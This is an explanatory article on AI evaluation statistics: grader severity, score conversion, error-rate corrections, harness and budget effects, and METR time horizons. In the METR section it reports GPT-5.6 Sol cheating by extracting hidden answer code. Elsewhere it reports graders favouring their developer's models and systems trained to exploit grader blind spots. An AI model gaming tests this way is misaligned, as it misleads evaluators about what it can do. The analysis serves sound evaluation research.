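People often choose a grader by its agreement with human marks, so Sunkavalli tested whether severity distorts that choice. Sunkavalli estimated each grader's severity on half the essays, removed it from the marks on the other half, and ranked the graders again by kappa. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of graders changed order, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in kappa, and a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to rule out chance. Sunkavalli therefore found no large effect, but could have missed reversals smaller than that. The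 result applies to the ranking of graders, not the ranking of the students or systems they mark.

A single offset describes a grader well only if the grader is equally harsh at every level of quality. On the ENEM essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this *scale compression* comes from errors in the human marks. The lowest-marked essays include some that people marked too low by mistake, and any second grader will tend to score those higher. The ASAP essays allow a cleaner test, because Sunkavalli could sort them by one person's marks and compare the models with the other person's. All eleven models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. The third set showed no compression, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern.

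These results come from a single-author preprint. All the models ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, and had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before marking. The human reference for ENEM is imperfect because it has only one set of marks per essay, taken from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked each essay. If those markers were generous, every model would look harsher than it is, but the 219-point gap between the models would stay the same. The marks, code and raw responses are public for checking. The individual offsets may matter less now that newer models have appeared.

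### Severity depends on the task

Other studies confirm that two graders can agree on most marks even when one is harsher, and the harsher grader in these studies isn't always the language model. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) had models mark 92 student diagrams of software designs against 40 criteria each, and compared the marks with those of teaching assistants. The models were right on 85–89% of the criteria. The most accurate, GLM 4.7 (88.56%), still gave lower marks than the assistants on average, and another model's marks were too low 5.6 times as often as they were too high.

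The error went the other way on mathematical proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had human graders mark language models' solutions to that year's USA Math Olympiad, then had three models mark them using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of marking. Two of the three, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, regularly gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning, inflating scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but clearly favoured solutions by models from its own developer, OpenAI. Claude 3.7 favoured OpenAI's models by 8.1%, while o3-mini, also from OpenAI, gave them 3.7% fewer points. This kind of bias distorts comparisons between systems more than equal severity towards all of them does, because it doesn't cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

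A model's severity depends on the instructions, even on the same task. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall mark instead of five competency marks for the same Brazilian essays, some models became much harsher and others much more lenient, with shifts of up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed how the models ranked by severity, but rewording the English one changed the ranking considerably. A model's severity under one rubric is therefore a poor predictor of its severity under another.

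### Three conversions

If the answers still exist, it is usually better to have one grader mark them all again than to convert the scores. Sunkavalli's 110,571 model calls cost about $460, less than half a cent each. Conversion is for cases where regrading isn't possible, perhaps because people did the original marking or a company has withdrawn the model. It needs anchors, which here are answers that both graders have marked.

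The *mean offset* adds the difference between the two graders' means to each of B's marks:

converted mark = b + (μ_A − μ_B)

With the means of 70 and 60 from the first table, B's 75 becomes 75 + 10 = 85. The *linear* conversion also matches the standard deviations:

converted mark = μ_A + (σ_A / σ_B) × (b − μ_B)

B's 75 is 15 points above B's mean, or 1.5 standard deviations. The mark 1.5 standard deviations above A's mean is 70 + 2 × 15 = 100. A gave that answer 100 in the table, so the linear conversion is right and the offset conversion is 15 points too low. The offset conversion is right only for answers near the mean, or when the two graders' marks have the same spread. However, the linear conversion can produce marks outside the scale, as when it turns B's 80 into 110 out of 100.

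The *equipercentile* conversion matches positions in the two distributions. If 93% of the answers get 75 or less from B, it converts 75 into the mark that 93% of the answers get or fall below with A. In symbols, with F for the share of answers at or below a mark,

converted mark = F_A⁻¹(F_B(b))

This method can follow a curved relationship, such as when B scores all good answers near the top and A separates them. But it has to estimate two whole distributions instead of two means and two standard deviations. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter on educational tests, recommends reasonably large samples for it and describes ways to smooth the distributions first. All three methods link the scales but don't necessarily equate them. Equating requires much more, including equally reliable scores.

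A conversion puts B's marks on A's scale, which isn't the same as predicting what A would give. The best straight-line prediction includes the correlation:

predicted mark = μ_A + r × (σ_A / σ_B) × (b − μ_B)

With r = 1, this gives 100 for B's 75, as before. With r = 0.5, it gives 85, because B's high mark is then only weak evidence that A would also give a high mark. The linear conversion would still give 100, the mark with the same relative standing on A's scale. Moses shows how much the errors of the two methods differ. If σ is the standard deviation of A's marks, the typical error is σ√(1 − r²) for the prediction and σ√(2(1 − r)) for the linear conversion. At r = 0.5, the linear conversion's typical error is σ, so for individual answers the converted marks are no closer to A's marks than A's average is.

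### How well the conversions worked

Sunkavalli tested the conversions on the ENEM essays over 200 random splits. Each split used 100 anchor essays with human marks to adjust each model and 400 other essays to check the result. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference from the human mark, averaged over the models. The last two columns are for Nova Lite only, with a pass mark of 600.

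| Conversion | Error in points | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset accounted for most of the reduction in error, and it needed few anchor essays. Ten brought the error down to 167, and thirty brought it down to 162. The further gain from the linear method is too small to distinguish from chance. For Nova Lite, the offset cut the wrongly failed essays from 56% to 10% of the total, but it also caused 16% to pass that should have failed. That left 26% of all essays misclassified, which is far too many for a decision about any one student.

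Giving every essay the average human mark, without reading it, would produce an error of about 180 points. This is one standard deviation of the human marks, since Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations. The unconverted marks were worse than this baseline on average, with an error of 191 points, and the linear method's error was only about a seventh smaller than the baseline's.

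Sunkavalli attributes the equipercentile method's poor result to overfitting, meaning that it fit chance features of the 100 anchors. Moses's formulas suggest a more basic cause. With a correlation of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 180, they give an error of 176 for a linear conversion that matches the spreads and 154 for a prediction. The equipercentile method also matches the spreads, so its error of 178 is about what one would expect even with unlimited anchors. Sunkavalli's linear method has an error of 154 in the table, which suggests that it worked more like a prediction than like a conversion that matches the spreads. If so, the test doesn't show that matching the spread improves on a plain offset.

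Moses cites a recommendation to link two different tests by matching their distributions only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more. None of the twelve models' scores correlate nearly that strongly with the human marks used here, though these marks are noisy.

Conversion works much better for averages, which comparisons between AI systems usually rely on. Suppose a school marks one year's essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good set the next year with Sonnet 4.6. The average would appear to fall by 133 points. Adjusting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials. Disagreements about individual essays mostly cancel in an average, leaving mainly the offset to correct. But the new answers must resemble the anchors. With scale compression, an offset estimated from mediocre answers would be too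 small for a system that writes excellent ones.

### Correcting graders that only pass or fail

Many graders give only a pass or a fail. Their severity consists of two rates: the share *a* of correct answers that the grader passes, and the share *b* of wrong answers that it passes. (Statisticians call *a* the sensitivity and 1 − *b* the specificity.) If a share θ of a system's answers is really correct, the grader reports a pass rate of

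p = θa + (1 − θ)b

Rearranging gives p − b = θ(a − b), and so

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders. In the table, two graders mark the same system, which answers half the questions correctly.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
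|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed (a) | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answers passed (b) | 20% | 5% |
| Reported pass rate | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55% | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 5 = 37.5% |
| Corrected pass rate | (55 − 20) / 70 = 50% | (37.5 − 5) / 65 = 50% |

The 17.5-point difference between the reports comes entirely from the graders. No fixed offset would correct the scores of all systems, because the bias depends on θ. The lenient grader overstates the score of a system with fewer than two thirds of its answers correct and understates the score of a better one. It also multiplies differences between systems by *a* − *b*, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. The ranking stays the same, apart from chance, as long as both rates are the same for every system and *a* is larger than *b*.

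People have to check a sample of the graded answers to measure *a* and *b*, and the uncertainty from that sample carries over to the corrected score. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the lenient grader's corrected 50% has a margin of about 8 points either way if it marked 1,000 answers and people checked 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. Using the same 200 human checks on a random sample of the system's own answers would estimate the system's accuracy to within 7 points without a model grader. Correction becomes worthwhile when the grader is more accurate, or when one set of human checks can be used for many evaluations.

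Lee and colleagues examined this trade-off on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None of the seven model graders they tried was accurate enough to beat human checks alone, though the best came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six systems they tested, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so many comparisons between systems would remain undecided.

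### When the correction fails

The correction divides by a − b, so it becomes unreliable when a grader passes wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires this difference to be nonzero, but a small difference still magnifies errors. If a − b is 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points in the measured pass rate becomes an error of 20 percentage points in the corrected one.

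A grader that looks for faults can miss them without its scores showing it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model grader that monitors AI agents handling customers' transactions and detects only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. If it caught a fifth of all faults and raised no false alarms, a reported fault rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. But this correction leaves a reported 0% at 0%, whatever the grader's sensitivity. A grader that cannot detect certain kinds of fault will report 0% for them however common they are, so only independent human checks can show whether those faults are absent or undetected.

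Correcting scores for grader error distorts comparisons most seriously when the error rates differ between systems. Suppose two systems each answer half the questions correctly, and a lenient grader passes 90% of correct answers from both. It also passes 20% of the first system's wrong answers but 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. The reported pass rates are then 55% and 65%. If the error rates measured on the first system are applied to both, the first system's score is corrected to 50%, but the second's becomes (65 − 20) / 70 = 64%. The correction widens a false gap of 10 points to 14. A system trained against the grader is especially likely to have unusual error rates, since training may have taught it to make mistakes that the grader misses.

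In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real example of this in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (a − b = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09).

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
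|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both systems | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separately for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong system ahead by 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for the false assumption that the error rates are equal, so it can be narrow even when the result is wrong. Separate corrections did not produce a confident wrong answer, but their results were too uncertain to be useful.

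PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human-checked accuracy on a sample of the system's own answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rates on all the answers and on the sample. The fraction shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor, so the method falls back on the human checks instead of dividing by a tiny number. Here it ranked the two systems correctly but overstated the lead threefold. It did better on the mathematics questions, where the two systems were practically equal. Its estimates showed no clear difference between them, while the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points.

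Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ and related methods become biased if the human-checked sample contains a different proportion of correct answers from the full set, as happens when someone reuses an old sample or deliberately collects hard cases. The older Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a sample as long as *a* and *b* stay the same. PPI++ therefore suits evaluations with a fresh random sample from each system. If an existing sample with a different mix is used instead, the Rogan–Gladen correction is more suitable, but the error rates need checking for each system.

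Fiedler recommends reporting *a*, *b* and *a* − *b* for every system, with confidence intervals, and treating a clear difference in *a* − *b* between systems as a warning against a shared correction. The lack of a clear difference doesn't show that a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *a* − *b* included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen its false lead. When two systems are nearly tied, even a small mismatch in their error rates can change which one scores higher.

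### Keeping a grader's scale steady

A company can change the model behind a grader's name, which also changes the grader's scale. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays. Four pairs were successive versions in one family, and the fifth was two generations of Llama.

| Change of version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
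| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, and they went in different directions. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. Agreement with human marks also clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that the updates would shift severity but not agreement. The study can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that runs them on the platform, though a user of the platform would see the same shift either way.

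The first precaution is to *pin* the version, which means requesting a specific dated model instead of a name that the company can redirect to a newer one. Pinning doesn't help once the company withdraws the model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study. Storing the answers as well as the marks is useful because a new grader can then mark them again.

Re-marking a fixed set of anchor essays at regular intervals catches unannounced changes in a grader. Sunkavalli compared the old and new marks essay by essay, and 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift in Claude Opus, needed about 100 essays. The change in mark had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably.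 The number of anchors should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would affect a decision. Tracking kappa instead needed more essays and didn't show the direction or size of the shift.

Moses warns that random errors accumulate when scores are converted through a chain of versions, such as from version 4 to version 3 and then from version 3 to version 2. Testing agencies guard against this by linking each new test to more than one old one. Between 1994 and 2016, for example, each new form of the SAT, an American college admissions test, was linked to four earlier forms. For graders, it is simpler to link every version directly to the same human-marked anchors.

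Graders that give marks on several criteria have another problem, the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of the answer influences every mark. In Sunkavalli's test, the correlation between marks that should have been unrelated fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when the grader marked each criterion in a separate call. Marking criteria separately makes a profile of strengths and weaknesses more credible, but it requires more calls.

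In *pairwise grading*, the grader chooses the better of two answers, so its severity doesn't affect the result. Graders A and B in the first table would make the same choice for every pair. However, the result is a win rate, which is only a relative measure, like an Elo rating.

A grader may still favour one side, for example by preferring longer answers or those of its own model. It may also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so that no ranking fits its choices. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a statistical model that estimates such preferences and their uncertainty. Random mistakes distort win rates too. If a grader picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever system wrote it, a system that gives the better answer in 90% of comparisons will appear to win 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of them. The correction for pass/fail graders recovers the 90%, again provided that the error rates hold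 for the systems being compared.

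## Matching the conditions of the run and allowing for noise

Even with the tasks and the grader fixed, one model can get two very different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, whose published scores on MMLU's exam questions include 63.7 and 48.8. The 15-point difference came from the evaluation harness. Scores also vary by chance. So before attributing a gap to the systems, one has to match the conditions of the two runs and estimate how large a gap chance could produce.

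### Prompts, providers and missing answers

GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions that left the Intelligence Index, has a simple format, with 198 questions and four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, compared four public programs for running it. Each had differently worded instructions, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that may be due entirely to chance with so few questions.

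Weaker models can lose much more. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs by Epoch AI, although guessing would earn 25%. The grader gave credit only to answers in the required form ("Answer:" and a letter), so the 15% partly measures whether the model follows formatting instructions.

An open model can also run on many companies' servers, and Epoch found that the choice of provider changed the score of every open model it tested. Some providers rejected requests above a rate limit, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Newly released models, which people most want to test, were affected most. The programming interface can also change scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, between its own interface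 and the standard one.

Epoch counted technical errors as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally removes them before publishing a score. Evaluators face the same choice with refusals. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 tasks and solves 63 of the other 90. It scores 63% if refusals count as failures and 70% if the evaluator drops the refused tasks. The lower score describes what a user would get, while the higher one is closer to the model's ability but overstates it if the refused tasks were the hard ones.

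If tasks are left out for technical reasons, one can at least calculate the largest possible effect on the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks, because the other 16 don't run reliably on Epoch's machines. A model that solved all 484 but would have failed the other 16 would score 100% instead of 96.8%, so leaving them out can't change a score by more than 3.2 percentage points. The real effect is probably much smaller. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving out the 16 tasks changes a score of 59.9% to 59.8%.

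### The harness

On tests where a model works through many steps, the harness usually matters more than the prompt. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a software project and a description of a bug, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. According to Epoch, switching the harness makes "up to an 11% difference" for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but it remains the best-documented example of harness effects.

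Epoch doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or percentages of the score. At a score of 70, an 11% difference would be 11 points if it means points and about 8 if it means a percentage of the score. An earlier Epoch report, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), suggests that it means points. Brand and Denain write that a good harness adds "up to 20%" and give three pairs of scores: 62.3 and 70.2 for Claude 3.7, 23 and 33.2 for GPT-4o, and 33 and 57.6 for DeepSeek R1. The gains are 8, 10 and 25 points, or 13%, 44% and 75% of the lower score, so "up to 20%" only makes sense as a rough number of points. The last pair combines a result from Epoch with one that DeepSeek reported, so conditions other than the harness may have differed.

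Some of these effects have little to do with skill at fixing bugs. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools that the harness provided, and those runs counted as failures. Developers also tune their models to particular harnesses. In the CORE-Bench Hard results that Batzner and colleagues analysed, switching from the CORE-Agent harness to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus but lowered that of another, so no fixed correction for the harness could work for both.

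Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests models with questions about large software projects, reports scores for two models in two set-ups each. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3 in the neutral mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 leads by 7.5 points when each model runs in its developer's product and by 6.3 when both run in mini-SWE-agent.

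### Budgets and attempts

An agent uses tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, at every step, and most evaluations limit how many it can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. The 59% is the largest gain, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it is relative or in percentage points.

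AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks but didn't help on HealthBench, a medical test. AISI suggests that a larger budget is most useful where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

The limit also affects which tasks a model fails. Tasks that take people longer need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of success on security tasks that take people about 2 hours. At 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take people 14 hours.

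Giving two models the same token budget makes the comparison fair, but the gap between their scores still depends on the budget chosen. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates their lead. AISI's estimated trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low limit can still be useful, because AISI found that without it the models succeeded too often to calculate how long a task they could handle.

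Evaluators can also spend a budget on several attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a single attempt, it has an 83% chance of solving each one at least once in five independent attempts. A model that solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half also averages 30%, but with five attempts it would solve just under 50% of the tasks. An average single-attempt score therefore can't be converted into a best-of-five score without results for each task.

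A benchmark's name doesn't always show how many attempts were made. When SWE-bench (2025) published GPT-5's result in its own minimal harness, it warned that OpenAI's figure came from a different system, Agentless, which proposes many edits and selects the best.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

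ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games in two harnesses, which differed in what the model could carry forward. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

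| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are each harness's best result, and they come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points. Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

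According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread in the press was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (TNW had published it too.) Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the gap has two parts:

99.9 − 7.8 = (99.9 − 62.7) + (62.7 − 7.8) = 37.2 + 54.9 = 92.1

The models differ by 54.9 points when run in the same harness. The other 37.2 points come from moving Astra to a different harness.

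OpenAI distinguishes two claims that need different set-ups. A *controlled comparison* tests whether one system outperforms another under shared conditions, so the tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed, and the harness is either shared or comes from a small set chosen in advance. A test of the *strongest performance* measures what a system can do when the set-up helps it as much as a capable user reasonably could. Astra's 62.7% is a controlled-comparison result, and its 99.9% is a strongest-performance result. ARC Prize makes much the same distinction and now labels and reports both kinds of result.

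The advantage of the controlled comparison is that the evaluator's effort doesn't affect the result. Epoch warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test, and one model may get more of that work than another. For the same reason, SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in the same minimal harness. But a shared harness handicaps some models more than others. For example, a harness that discards reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on preserved reasoning more than a model that wasn't.

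For questions of risk, the strongest performance matters more, since an attacker won't be limited to the evaluator's minimal harness. It also matters to a customer who will use the developer's own product. It is hard to know when the search for a better set-up has gone far enough. OpenAI recommends calling a score a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget. OpenAI has an interest here, because its models do well with features such as condensed conversations, and it proposes its own Codex as a possible shared harness for coding tests. Its suggestion of a fixed set of harnesses still seems sensible if the set includes some from its competitors.

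It is worth checking that any harness works before trusting a new score from it. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by first reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve for a model's chance of success against task length, and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's *time horizon*. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

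| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | – |

The results differ so much because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge a model like Sol. The point where the curve crosses 50% therefore depends on a handful of long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of them. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

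METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because a copied answer is no evidence that the model could do the work. But the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had had no chance to cheat, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. Discarding those attempts may make the estimate too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. The 270-hour estimate instead reflects how often the model gets past the grader by any means.

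Two models' horizons are therefore comparable only if cheating is treated the same way for both. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating. Sol, the newer model, has an estimate of 11.3 hours, which looks worse than the unrevised 13 but better than the revised 6, although Sol's interval is wide enough to include 6. Even when the same rule is used, the result depends on how well the reviewers detect cheating.

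### Changing a test without breaking the series

In January, METR (2026) also changed the test itself, replacing its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. At the same time, it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

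METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite instead of just adding new models to the old series. Some estimates changed a lot. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one.

Because the tasks and the software changed together, METR also needed to separate their effects. It ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect and compared their success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. It then ran three models on the new suite in both, and their horizons differed by at most three minutes. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance, and only a small share from the software. The re-tested models are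 anchors, like the essays that two graders both marked.

Re-testing makes the models comparable within version 1.1, but it doesn't make the two versions measure the same thing. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Since 2023, the best horizon has doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. For the trend since 2019, METR had to join old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series. The revision cut the horizons of the early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Re-testing might have lowered the older models' values too, in which case the joined trend is too flat. METR has also corrected a modelling error (METR 2026, its February progress report), so the version of the calculation needs checking as well as the version of the tasks.

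Epoch took a similar approach when it upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Scores rose significantly, so it re-tested the key models, changed the version number to 2.0.0 and left older results out of its default graph.

### How much chance can explain

If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual measure of chance variation is the *standard error*:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

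With p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is 3.0 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 77% is compatible with a true score of about 71% to 83%. When two scores are independent, their squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 3.0²) = 4.2 points. The gap between 74% and 80% that Epoch found for gpt-oss is only 1.4 times that, so it could easily be due to chance.

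This calculation is slightly too simple for Epoch's case because all the settings used the same questions. But 74% and 80% were the lowest and highest of several averages, which differ more than two typical averages do. More tellingly, Epoch saw variation of about this size without changing any settings.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the gap between two GPQA Diamond scores for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Even a single run near 60% has a standard error of only 3.5 points, so the 10-point gap probably reflects different conditions. Epoch couldn't identify the differences because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

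### Comparing systems on the same tasks

Two systems that take the same test usually do badly on the same tasks, so the difference between their scores is more precise than it would be if their scores were independent.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 130 | 20 |
| A fails | 10 | 40 |

A solves 150 tasks (75%) and B solves 140 (70%). For each task, let d be A's result minus B's, so that d is 1 on the 20 tasks that only A solves, −1 on the 10 that only B solves, and 0 on the other 170. The average of d is (20 − 10) / 200 = 0.05, the 5-point lead. Its variance is the average of d² minus the square of the average:

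(20 + 10) / 200 − 0.05² = 0.1475

The standard error of the lead is therefore √(0.1475 / 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. If A and B had each attempted a different set of 200 tasks, it would be

√((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200) = 0.045

or 4.5 points. The 170 tasks on which the systems agree add nothing to the difference, whereas with separate sets the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks affects each score independently.

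The paired comparison still doesn't settle which system is better, because its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points and so includes zero. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the 30 tasks on which they disagree, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time. At these rates, a 5-point lead would equal two standard errors with about 236 shared tasks, or with about 636 tasks per system if the systems took different ones.

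None of this can be done with the totals alone. Scores of 75% and 70% would also result if A solved every task B solved plus 10 more, with a standard error of 1.5 points, or if A alone solved 60 tasks and B alone solved 50, with a standard error of 5.2 points. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each response with its score and the test conditions, and notes that they usually discard this information after computing the total. The paper's collection, OpenEval, holds more than 10 million such responses.

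### These tasks or all such tasks

A standard error depends on what would vary if somebody repeated the evaluation. Running the same tasks again changes only the model's luck on each task. Drawing new tasks of the same kind also changes which tasks it faces. If p_i is the chance of solving task i and the evaluator runs each of n tasks K times, the two standard errors are

for these tasks: √(average of p_i(1 − p_i) / (nK))

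for all such tasks: √([variance of p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i) / K] / n)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and a 50% chance on each of another 100. Its expected score is 70%. If p_i is its chance of success on task i, the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.17 and the variance of p_i is 0.04.

| Runs per task | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for all such tasks |
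|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 8 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

More runs can eliminate the first kind of error but not the second. A company can use the first column to find out whether a new model is better on its own fixed list of jobs. To claim that the model is "better at programming", it needs the second column, because that claim covers tasks outside the list. Even the second column assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, which is a strong assumption for most benchmarks because they are built from tasks that were available and easy to grade.

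METR's intervals allow for new tasks as well as new runs. The original interval for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes, which includes its new value of 214. This doesn't show that the revision came from random variation, because the two suites share most of their tasks. METR points out that such intervals overstate how much a result would vary between runs.

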